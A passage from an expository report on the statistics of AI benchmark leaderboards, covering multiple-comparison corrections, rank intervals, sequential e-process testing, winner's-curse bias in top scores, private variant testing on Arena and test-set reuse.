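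The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. It compares the k-th smallest of the six p-values with k × 0.05/6, finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below that threshold, and counts the k smallest p-values as significant. Four results are significant, including 0.027, which is above its own threshold but counts because a larger p-value meets its threshold.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
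|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.0083, survives | 0.0083, survives | 0.0083, survives |
| 0.009 | 0.0083, fails | 0.0100, survives | 0.0167, survives |
| 0.027 | 0.0083, fails | 0.0125, fails | 0.0250, survives |
| 0.031 | 0.0083, fails | 0.0167, fails | 0.0333, survives |
| 0.045 | 0.0083, fails | 0.0250, fails | 0.0417, fails |
| 0.40 | 0.0083, fails | 0.0500, fails | 0.0500, fails |

Holm's method never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni and needs no extra assumptions. The only advantage Demšar found in Bonferroni is that it is easier to describe and draw.

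### Correlated tests

The 84% figure is too high for a real leaderboard because the 36 tests share models. A model that was lucky with the questions tends to beat several others at once, so false positives cluster in fewer samples, although their average number is still 1.8. For nine equally good models whose scores are all equally correlated, the chance of at least one false positive is about 57%.

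Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any correlation between tests, though they can be stricter than necessary. Arawjo warns against overly conservative corrections when models share the same items. In the nine-model case, Bonferroni requires a z-score of 3.20 for each pair, only slightly above the 3.10 that an exact correction would require. The difference is larger when the tests nearly duplicate each other, as when a developer compares one model with ten neighbouring checkpoints of another. The standard proof for Benjamini–Hochberg covers independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation, but not comparisons of all pairs.

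### Which tests belong to the family

The right correction depends on the claim. With nine models, the Bonferroni thresholds are as follows.

| Claim | Tests | Threshold for p | z-score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model beats one rival named in advance | 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 |
| The new model beats each of the eight others | 8 | 0.00625 | 2.73 |
| The whole ranking is right | 36 | 0.0014 | 3.20 |

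The middle row applies only if the analyst chose the model before seeing the scores. Picking the top scorer from the results implicitly compares all nine models. If the models are equally good and the analyst tests the top scorer against the other eight with a threshold of 0.00625, the chance of at least one false claim is about 14% instead of 5%. A claim about whichever model came first therefore needs a correction for all 36 pairs.

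Chandrahas used that family in July 2026 to reanalyse nine models from Meta's Llama 3 report, whose accuracy on the 14,042 questions of MMLU ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant: Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o (0.8 points), Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B (1.0) and GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B (1.3). All three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065, which already includes the correction and can be compared directly with 0.05. They are identical because Holm's method never gives a result a lower adjusted p-value than the result before it on the list.

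These three gaps would be significant without a correction or with Benjamini–Hochberg, because the published accuracies imply uncorrected p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. They are not significant under Holm's method, which had already found the other 33 pairs significant and therefore compared the smallest of the three p-values with a threshold of 0.05/3 = 0.017.

Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because the results for individual questions were not public. Pairing would probably change the outcome. Under Wang's rule for the variance of a paired gap, all three z-scores would be above 3, and all three gaps would still be significant after Holm's correction. But clustering by subject could increase the standard errors again, and Meta's table does not show whether all nine models were tested under the same conditions.

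### Tests across several data sets

Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test for comparing two algorithms over many data sets because the paired t-test has three problems. The t-test averages the differences in accuracy, and that average is hard to interpret because a one-point difference may mean different things on different data sets. In small samples, it also needs the differences to be roughly normal, but a small sample can't show whether they are. Finally, one extreme data set can distort both the average and its standard error. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size instead of averaging them, which makes it less sensitive to all three problems.

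Demšar also rejected counting only the data sets on which one algorithm won significantly. If A beat B on all of 1,000 data sets, but never by a significant margin, a count of significant wins would show a tie, even though winning on every data set is overwhelming evidence that A is better.

For more than two algorithms, Demšar recommended the Friedman test. It ranks the k algorithms separately on each of N data sets and calculates each one's average rank, Rⱼ. If all the algorithms were equivalent, every average rank would be close to (k + 1)/2. The test statistic is

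χ² = (12N/(k(k + 1))) × (ΣRⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4).

Demšar's example adds two more versions of C4.5 to the earlier comparison on 14 data sets. The untuned version had an average rank of 3.143. The two versions with one setting tuned had average ranks of 2.000 and 2.893, and the version with both settings tuned had 1.964. The statistic is 9.28, which is significant at the 5% level, so at least some versions differ.

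The Nemenyi test then looks for the pairs that differ. Two algorithms differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

CD = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N)),

where q grows with the number of algorithms. For four algorithms q is 2.569, so the critical difference is 1.25. The best and worst versions are only 1.18 apart, so the test finds no significant pair even though the Friedman test found a difference somewhere. *MARS* (2026) notes that the Nemenyi test often misses real differences when there are few data sets.

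The result would change with a smaller family of comparisons. If the researchers had planned only to test whether tuning improves on the untuned version, they would make three comparisons instead of six. They would then compare the p-values of 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607 with Holm's thresholds of 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, and find two of the three tuned versions significantly better than the untuned one.

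Demšar introduced the critical-difference diagram to display such results. It places the algorithms along a line by average rank and draws a bar across each group whose members don't differ significantly. If an algorithm is under two bars, the data are insufficient to tell which of the two groups it belongs to.

These tests assume that the data sets are independent and that the score on each is reliable. Three competitions with similar mathematics problems provide less evidence than three unrelated tests, but the formulas count both as three independent data sets. The Wilcoxon test also assumes that differences are symmetrically distributed. The usual approximation for the Friedman test needs more than about ten data sets and five algorithms; with fewer, analysts use exact tables.

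A more serious flaw in the Nemenyi test is that its result for two algorithms, A and B, depends on which other algorithms are in the study. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) gives an example in which A and B each win on ten of 20 data sets by the same margin, so they are equal when tested alone. After three other algorithms join the comparison, the average ranks of A and B differ by 1.5, which the test counts as significant. Other algorithms can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with three much stronger algorithms in the pool, the rank-based test detected a real difference between A and B 4.6% of the time, compared with 94% for a sign test on the two alone.

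The problem also appears with real data. Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of naive Bayes, a simple classifier, on 54 data sets, each time with two of five other classifiers in the pool. The difference was significant for seven of the ten possible pools, while the Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.0002 whatever else was in the pool. A researcher could also widen the apparent lead of a new algorithm by adding weakened versions of it to the study. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend Wilcoxon or sign tests for each pair, with a family-wise correction.

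### From pairwise tests to rank intervals

Analysts can also use corrected tests of all pairs to give each model a rank interval, the range of leaderboard positions it could hold, by counting how many models are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. In the reanalysis of the Llama 3 report, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each have a rank interval of 1–2, Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B have 5–6, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B have 8–9. The other three models have exact ranks of 3, 4 and 7.

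The guarantee depends on which comparisons are corrected together. Correcting over all pairs of models gives rank intervals that have a 95% probability of all containing the true ranks. A reader who picks a model after seeing the ranking needs this simultaneous guarantee. Correcting separately for each model gives narrower intervals, but the 95% guarantee then applies only to each interval on its own.

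*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, June 2026) uses the second kind. For each model, it applies Holm's method twice at the 2.5% level, once to find better models and once to find worse ones. In simulations with tied models, these intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with 66% for bootstrap intervals.

They also applied the method to about 140,000 Arena votes and compared the results with Arena's rank spread, which relies on overlapping score intervals. Under the new method, the rank range stayed the same for 23 of the 45 models, widened for 21 and narrowed for one. Most changes were small, and one of the largest was for Claude Sonnet 4, from 27–32 to 25–35.

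This close agreement is partly a coincidence. If two scores have equal and independent errors, their 95% intervals do not overlap when the z-score for their difference exceeds 2.77. Holm's threshold for 44 rivals starts at 3.25 and falls below 2.77 once only a few rivals remain. Arena's rule is therefore about as strict as a proper correction for a table of this size. With 300 models, Holm's threshold would start at about 3.8, and the rank spread would more often be too narrow.

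A rank interval for one task doesn't predict a model's rank on a new task, so Neuhof and Benjamini also calculate prediction intervals. They take a low quantile of the model's lower limits across all tasks and a high quantile of its upper limits. More questions per task make the individual ranks more certain, but the prediction interval stays wide if the model's true rank varies between tasks. Their charts for 44 prediction models on 51 tabular data sets use settings that guarantee only 45% coverage of a new task's rank, although coverage in simulations was much higher.

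### Why subjects mattered more than prompts

The unit of analysis can matter as much as the correction. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) analysed 15 models on MMLU, with 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. Grouping these answers differently changes the standard error of the average gap between two models, but not the gap itself.

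Every model had an exact rank when each answer counted as a separate unit, and also when the unit was a prompt wording, averaged over all subjects and questions. When the unit was a subject, many intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. A random 57 of the 100 prompt wordings still gave a clear ranking, so the overlap was not due to the smaller number of units.

Changing the prompt tends to move the models' scores together, so the gaps between them stay nearly constant. Changing the subject changes the gaps, because models have different strengths. For example, the models separated into distinct groups on clinical knowledge, but almost all were statistically equivalent on virology. Some of the variation between subjects is noise, since each subject's average covers only 100 questions while each prompt's covers all 5,700. A similar analysis within single subjects also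 found more variation between questions than between prompts. The clear ranking therefore holds only for these subjects and questions.

Neuhof and Benjamini also tested whether models differed by more than two percentage points, treating smaller differences as unimportant. With this margin, the rank intervals overlapped even when single answers were the units of analysis, so many of the exact ranks had depended on very small differences between models.

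### Checking a leaderboard as it grows

All these corrections assume that the analyst looks at the data once, after a number of items fixed in advance. Leaderboard operators often look after every batch and stop when the ranking seems clear. Each look is another opportunity for a significant gap to appear by chance, and stopping when one appears makes the error final. If two models are equally good, testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches raises the false-positive rate to 14%, and testing after each of ten raises it to 19%.

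More models make the problem worse. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their rank intervals 200 times. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs, despite correcting for the number of models.

An e-process avoids this by measuring evidence as a gambler's capital. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets a fixed fraction of the current capital that model A will outscore model B on the next item. If the fraction is 25%, the capital is multiplied by 1.25 when only A is right, by 0.75 when only B is right, and stays the same when they agree. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the capital isn't expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. An analyst who declares A better only when the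 capital reaches 20 can therefore check it after every item and stop at any time, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring A better.

In the earlier comparison on 500 tasks, A alone solved 40 and B alone solved 25. The gambler ends with

1.25⁴⁰ × 0.75²⁵ ≈ 5.7,

well short of 20. Even with the best possible stake, reaching 20 takes a z-score of about 2.5, whereas a single planned test in one direction needs only 1.64. The best stake depends on the unknown gap, so Khosravi and Huo average the capital of five gamblers with stakes between 3% and 50%.

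To rank several models, the method lists every possible ordering, including ties, and runs a separate e-process for each direction of each pair. It discards an ordering once the average capital of the bets that should fail under that ordering reaches 20, and it reports only statements that hold in every remaining ordering. There are 13 orderings for three models but 545,835 for eight, so larger leaderboards need a faster algorithm. The models' scores can be correlated in any way, and an operator can stop testing a model once, for example, its place in the top three is settled. The list of models must be fixed in advance, and a fixed benchmark's items must come in random order.

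Khosravi and Huo found that a single planned look loses little power if it comes halfway through the benchmark or later. This applies mainly to claims about a fixed benchmark, where each scored item also reduces what remains unknown. As the 500-task example shows, the loss of power can be larger for claims about an unlimited supply of similar questions.

*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses prediction noise instead. Its method, BB-EDGE, updates the evidence after each complete run of a fixed benchmark and applies a version of Holm's correction to the e-processes. In simulations with ten models and up to 100 runs, BB-EDGE produced no false claims when the analyst checked after every run, while Holm-corrected t-tests produced at least one in 21% to 30% of cases.

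They also tested ten open models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The ranking from a single run differed from the ranking over all 20 runs nearly half the time, always because of three closely matched models. BB-EDGE resolved 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs. These results apply only to repeated runs on the same questions.

When a benchmark gains new items, the quantity being estimated changes, so old evidence no longer applies directly. Gao and colleagues restart every e-process at 1 and divide the 5% error allowance among the versions of the benchmark, for example 2.5% for the first and 1.25% for the second. Frequent updates therefore make it harder to tell models apart on each version.

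### Whether to correct routinely

Corrections reduce power. If a benchmark is large enough to detect a given gap between two models with 80% power, a Bonferroni correction for 36 pairs lowers that power to about 35%, and restoring it takes about twice as many items. Many benchmarks are already too small to separate models with neighbouring ranks, so a correction may mainly turn real differences into apparent ties.

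The choice of family can also seem arbitrary. A gap with a p-value of 0.01 is significant in a paper that compares two models but may not be in one that compares nine, even though the evidence about those two models is the same. An author could avoid the stricter correction by splitting the comparisons across several papers.

It helps to correct only for the comparisons a claim depends on. A buyer choosing between two models named in advance doesn't need a correction for the other 35 pairs. To certify which four of ten models are best, Gao and colleagues first picked four candidates from separate pilot runs, then tested only whether each one beat each of the other six. This required 24 directional tests instead of 90. In their simplest simulation, it cut the average number of runs needed for confirmation from about 24 to 12. Authors can make such a choice credible by stating the family of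 comparisons before they see the results.

Holm's method also reduces the penalty for including clearly different models. In the Llama 3 reanalysis, it tested the three close gaps at thresholds of 0.017 or higher because the other 33 were clear, compared with 0.0014 under Bonferroni.

Controlling the false discovery rate is another option when a study screens many models and can tolerate a few errors. Demšar considered it less suitable for comparing algorithms because researchers must decide what rate is acceptable, but they face the same choice with the family-wise rate. A stronger objection is that easy comparisons can loosen the threshold for doubtful ones. Because the 33 clear gaps all counted as discoveries, Benjamini–Hochberg would have applied almost the uncorrected threshold of 0.05 to the three close gaps. A leaderboard operator could therefore weaken the correction for the top models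 by adding very weak ones.

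## Picking the winner and the bias it puts into top scores

Corrections for many comparisons reduce false claims that one model beats another, but they don't change the leader's score, which is too high on average. Suppose two models could each answer half of all similar questions, and luck independently moves each score to 48% or 52% with equal probability. Each score averages 50%, so it is unbiased. But the higher score is 52% three quarters of the time and 48% only when both models are unlucky, so it averages 51%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the oil.

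For several equally good models with independent errors, the expected inflation of the top score is

standard error × expected largest of J draws from a standard normal curve,

where J is the number of models. For ten models the expected largest draw is 1.54. A score near 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the best of ten such scores is about 2.8 points too high. If the errors of every two models have a correlation ρ, the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), because luck that all the models share can't decide which of them wins. A correlation of 0.7 cuts the 2.8 points to 1.5.

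| Equally good models | Inflation of the top score, independent errors (points) | Correlation of 0.7 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Real models differ in ability, and the inflation depends on how many of them are close to the lead. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated two models with true scores of 50% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The worse model won 43% of the time. The winning score averaged 51.5%, about 1.2 points above the winner's average true score of 50.3%. With true scores of 50% and 60%, the better model almost always won and the inflation was below 0.01 points.

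### A correction for every position

The same effect distorts the rest of a leaderboard. Among equally good models, those near the top have mostly been lucky and those near the bottom unlucky. Xu and colleagues define the rank-induced bias at position k as

b(k) = the expected value of (observed score − true score) for whichever model lands in position k.

The winner's curse is b(1). To estimate the bias, they use the m-out-of-N bootstrap, which redraws fewer tasks than the benchmark contains:

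1. Set m to N^0.9, rounded down. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, m is 268.
2. Draw m tasks at random with replacement, keeping all the models' results on each task together.
3. Rank the models on the drawn tasks. For the model in each position, subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 5,000 times and average the differences for each position.
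5. Multiply the averages by √(m/N), because scores on m tasks are noisier than scores on N.
6. Subtract the result for each position from the published score in that position.

The ordinary bootstrap, which draws all N tasks, removes too little when models are tied. Suppose that A and B are equally good and that A leads by luck. The bootstrap treats the observed scores as the true ones, so A starts every redraw with an advantage and B overtakes it too rarely. More tasks don't help, because the accidental lead and the noise in the redraws shrink at the same rate. Drawing fewer tasks does help, since the extra noise drowns out the accidental lead. For two equally good models, the normal approximation implies that the method recovers on average a share of

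1/√(1 + m/N)

of the true inflation. This is 71% for the ordinary bootstrap and 81% with 268 of 500 tasks. With only 41 tasks it would be 96%.

But small redraws also hide real differences. In the example with true scores of 50% and 60%, there is almost no inflation to remove, yet the method subtracts 0.18 points with 268 tasks and 0.82 points with 41. Xu and colleagues chose the exponent of 0.9 as a compromise before looking at the results.

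### Two tests of the correction

The first test used real results from 14 benchmarks. Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other, and repeated this 200 times. The top model's scores on the two halves differed by an average of 2.38 points across the benchmarks before correction and 0.73 points after. For the models ranked second to fifth, the correction removed about half of the error.

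These averages include some failures. On a LiveBench test of instruction following, the winner's error was still 3.2 points after correction, down from 7.8. For the second-place model on SWE-bench Verified, the correction turned an overestimate of 0.7 points into an underestimate of the same size.

The second test was a simulation, in which the true scores are known. Xu and colleagues fitted abilities and task difficulties to the SWE-bench Verified results and generated 100 artificial benchmarks from the fitted values. They compared their method with three others, including empirical Bayes, which pulls each score towards the leaderboard average, and sample splitting, which measures how far scores fall between two halves of the benchmark and rescales the fall to the full size. The last column of the table combines bias and random error.

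| Correction | Average error of the winner's score (points) | Root-mean-square error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Empirical Bayes | +1.10 | 1.75 |
| Sample splitting | +0.06 | 1.64 |

Sample splitting removed the most bias, but its corrections varied more from one benchmark to the next. Even with the best method, a typical corrected score was about 1.5 points from the true score. Corrected scores are still noisy, so they need confidence intervals as much as uncorrected ones do.

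### Fourteen leaderboards

Xu and colleagues then applied the correction to the full leaderboards of the same 14 benchmarks. The adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. They also recorded how often each model took each rank in the redraws, and gave it an interval containing at least 80% of its ranks. Starting from the top, they added models to a tier as long as all the intervals in that tier shared at least one rank. The top tier held more than one model on 12 of the 14 benchmarks.

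| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 43.4% | 4 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
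| WildBench (real users' requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The two largest adjustments were on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. Reducing it to half a point on SWE-bench Verified would take about 2,500 tasks.

In the February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, two entries shared first place, each a combination of a model and agent software. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the redraws, and the third entry did so in 26.4%. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation in the leaders' scores, 0.9 points. Exceeding that inflation is a lenient standard for a new record, since by Wang's rule a lead over one named rival must exceed about 3.6 points on this benchmark to be significant.

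The size of the leading tier depends heavily on the settings. On SWE-bench Verified, it grows from 13 models with 80% intervals to 24 with 95% intervals, and shrinks to four if tasks from the same software repository are treated as a cluster. Part of that drop may occur because the clustered version uses the noise level for all 500 tasks, while redraws of 268 tasks are about 37% noisier. The score adjustment barely changes with clustering, but it does depend on m, the number of tasks redrawn. The adjustment for first place, before averaging over the tied leaders, is 1.1 points with the standard exponent and up to 1.9 points with smaller exponents.

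The mathematical guarantee assumes that models fall into groups of exact equals with clear gaps between the groups. When real gaps are about as large as the noise, the method may remove too little or too much. The intervals describe each model separately, so they don't have the joint guarantee of corrected tests of all pairs. Xu and colleagues used one released set of answers, so their results don't show how the ranking would change if the models attempted the same tasks again. Those results also can't show whether test data leaked.

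### Variants that never reach the leaderboard

These corrections need the results of every candidate, but developers often test many versions of a model and publish only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this practice on Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In votes collected between January and March 2025, they found 27 private variants from Meta, tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Arena's separate leaderboard for images had another 16 from Meta. They found none from academic laboratories. The researchers acknowledge that many of them worked at Cohere, a competing developer.

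Choosing the best of many variants raises a score in two ways. The variants may differ in quality, in which case the higher score reflects a better model. The chosen variant may also have scored well partly by chance, and that part of the gain is the winner's curse.

Singh and colleagues simulated the combined gain but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in their summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the result depends entirely on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. The objection is sound, because the expected gain is proportional to the assumed spread. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

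That estimate is reasonable if luck is the only cause. With 3,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, a rating has a standard error of about 347/√3,000, or 6.3 points. The highest rating among 50 equally good variants would then be about 14 points too high, or somewhat less once ties are included. A gain of 11 points corresponds to a win rate of only 51.6%, but it can move a model up several places where ratings are close together.

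Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment, submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the intervals of roughly ±20 points overlap and that the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, with a z-score of about 1.1, but it doesn't refute the argument, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from ordinary noise. With errors of this size, keeping the better of two identical entries adds about 6 points on average, and keeping the best of 27 would add about 22. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, a gap that probably includes a real difference in quality.

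The inflation fades as users cast new votes after the release. If the early votes stay in the calculation, an 11-point inflation from the first 3,000 votes falls to 5.5 points after 3,000 more votes and to one point after 30,000 more. LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. More than half of the 11 points would remain after 2,000 fresh votes unless the calculation left out the older ones.

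Arena's policy has since changed, but it still permits the practice. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, any developer may test several unreleased variants as capacity allows. Arena sends the results to the developer privately, and a score stays preliminary until the model has "enough" fresh votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit, such as three variants at a time, and for permanent publication of every result, but the policy includes neither. However, once Arena begins testing a model that is already public, the developer cannot stop the test or withhold the score.

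A model can also lose its advantage because the public version differs from the one tested. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena currently requires developers who launch a model early on its platform to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical.

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data instead of none, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the gain with human voters could differ. It also denies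 any favouritism, saying its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that large companies submit more models because they develop more.

### Using one test set again and again

A developer can overfit to a test set without ever seeing its answers, because each score reveals a little about them. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied this problem in machine-learning competitions, where participants submit predictions repeatedly and see a score each time. If a participant fixes all k submissions in advance, the largest error among their scores on n test items grows only in proportion to √((log k)/n). If each submission can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow much faster, in proportion to √(k/n).

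Their example is an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a leaderboard uses 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels and a participant submits 400 random lists of answers. The best list would score about 52%. But the participant can keep the roughly 200 lists that scored above 50% and, for each item, choose the answer that most of them gave. The combined list would score about 57%, although it would be no better than guessing on any other items.

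The Ladder limits how much the scores reveal:

1. Record the participant's best published score so far.
2. Evaluate the new submission privately.
3. If it beats the recorded score by more than a set margin, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
4. Otherwise, show the old score again.

A participant whose submission fails learns only that it failed. With a margin of one percentage point, at most about 100 submissions can succeed, however many the participant makes. Blum and Hardt prove that a suitable margin keeps the error of the best published score to the order of (log k/n)^(1/3), even against deliberate attacks. They also give a version that sets its own margin, at one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the best earlier one. This is much less strict than the usual 1.96 standard errors, but it kept the bias small in a simulation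 of the attack.

They then applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition on the website Kaggle, and the top ten barely changed. Since that competition had shown little overfitting, the trial mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm to an honest contest. In paired tests on separate data, only two of the next nine submissions differed significantly from the public leader after a Bonferroni correction.

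Participants can weaken the Ladder's protection by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Language models face a more basic obstacle, because many benchmarks publish their answers. Developers can then score their models in private as often as they like, and no organiser can limit the feedback.

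### Rankings on fresh test sets

A new test set should show whether years of reuse have made scores meaningless. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had used for about ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, using the same sources and annotator instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Sampling error on the new sets was only about one point, too small to explain these drops.

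The order of the models hardly changed, however. Recht and colleagues found that each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set. Overfitting would normally shrink later models' gains on new images, because researchers had tuned those models against the old test set for longer. A harder test explains some of the increase, since scores near 100% leave little room for differences, but severe overfitting would still have pushed these figures well below one.

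The scores more likely fell because the new images were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how readily annotators had matched the images to their labels. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 12 points lower on one version and 2 points higher on another. The experiment doesn't rule out that reuse of the original set caused an equal drop for every model, but such a drop wouldn't change their order.

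One possible reason for the limited overfitting is that researchers unintentionally follow something like the Ladder. If they adopt a new method only when it clearly beats the old one, they ignore most small fluctuations in the scores. The models may also have been too similar to overfit in very different ways.

Moritz Hardt, who helped to design the Ladder, has since written a book on benchmarks. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine, and considers them broken but fixable. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he thinks the evidence shows that benchmarks contribute to science more through their rankings than through the scores themselves. Rankings on ImageNet carry over well to many other image data sets.

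This evidence is strongest for models whose scores are far apart. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested had original scores between 21% and 83%, so moderate noise could hardly change the overall order. The order did change at the top, where the gaps were small. On the new images, the original leader (82.9%) fell to third and the model that had been fourth (82.5%) rose to first, though both scored 72.2% after rounding.

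## How often state-of-the-art claims survive statistical checks

Authors call a model "state of the art" when it has the best result so far. Oh (2026), in *Position*, searched the abstracts of papers accepted at six major AI conferences and found the phrase or a variant in 5,974 of the 20,610 from 2025 (29%). This only roughly measures how common such claims are, because some abstracts merely mention earlier state-of-the-art methods and others make the claim in different words.

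### What authors report

Few authors publish what a reader would need to check a state-of-the-art claim. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, cites this as the share that conducted a statistical test, but it also includes papers with error bars and no test, so the share with a test may be lower. Nearly all of these papers predate Miller's guide to error bars, and practice may have improved since.

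The error bars that do exist may also be unreliable, because the usual standard error assumes that items are sampled randomly. Only 17% of the benchmarks in the review used random sampling for any of their items, and 39% took at least some items from whatever data was easy to obtain.

In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports that developers published with open-weight language models, drawn at random from 64 eligible ones. Four of the 14 reports from before 2024 stated more than one training run or gave a spread across runs, and none of the 26 later reports did. If the date made no difference, the chance of all four falling in the earlier group would be about 1%, although a different dividing year might give weaker evidence. Cost is a likely reason for the decline, since each extra run of a large model uses a full training budget.

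For a buyer choosing between finished models, a more relevant finding is that 22 of the 40 reports copied some or all of the competing models' scores from other reports, and only eight reran the competing models under one setup. Language models coded the reports for this study, and no human has checked the coding yet, but a script confirmed that each supporting quotation exists, and the two main coders agreed well on these questions.

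Researchers who test their own methods nearly always report that those methods win. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on training classifiers when one category is rare. Of 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported it as the best overall. The only study that found no advantage over simple baselines was the only one that registered its protocol in advance. A method that led in one study ranked below the newly proposed method in every later study that included it.

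Claimed improvements can also be too small to measure reliably. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collected 157 headline improvements from papers that used AI judges to score answers, and found them to be about as large as the measurement error. Only 17 of the comparisons were strictly like for like, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Three diagnostics on ten leaderboards

Oh took the top 20 models on each of ten public leaderboards (14 models on two of them) and compared every pair. Each leaderboard ranks models by their average score over several tasks. For each pair, Oh calculated the differences between the two models' scores task by task and applied three diagnostics to the model with the better average:

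1. **Effect size:** the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across tasks. It should exceed 0.2.
2. **Win rate:** the share of tasks on which the model with the better average wins. It should exceed 60%.
3. **Breakdown point:** the smallest share of tasks whose removal would reverse the order. It should exceed 20%.

A pair of models counts as fragile if it fails any of the three checks. Suppose that model A beats model B by 10 points on four tasks and loses by 2 points on six. A's average lead is 2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 6.2, so the effect size is 0.45. Removing three of A's four best tasks reverses the order, so the breakdown point is 30%. But A wins only 40% of the tasks, which makes the pair fragile.

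The table also shows how many pairs differed significantly in a Wilcoxon test across tasks, without a correction for the number of pairs.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Significant pairs | Fail effect size | Fail win rate | Fail breakdown point | Fragile pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (language) | 57 | 75% | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% |
| LiveBench (language) | 21 | 49% | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% |
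| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 64% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 42% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 9% | 30% | 35% | 32% | 46% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 36% | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% |
| TabArena, regression | 13 | 38% | 3% | 47% | 55% | 58% |
| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 7% | 44% | 42% | 52% | 59% |
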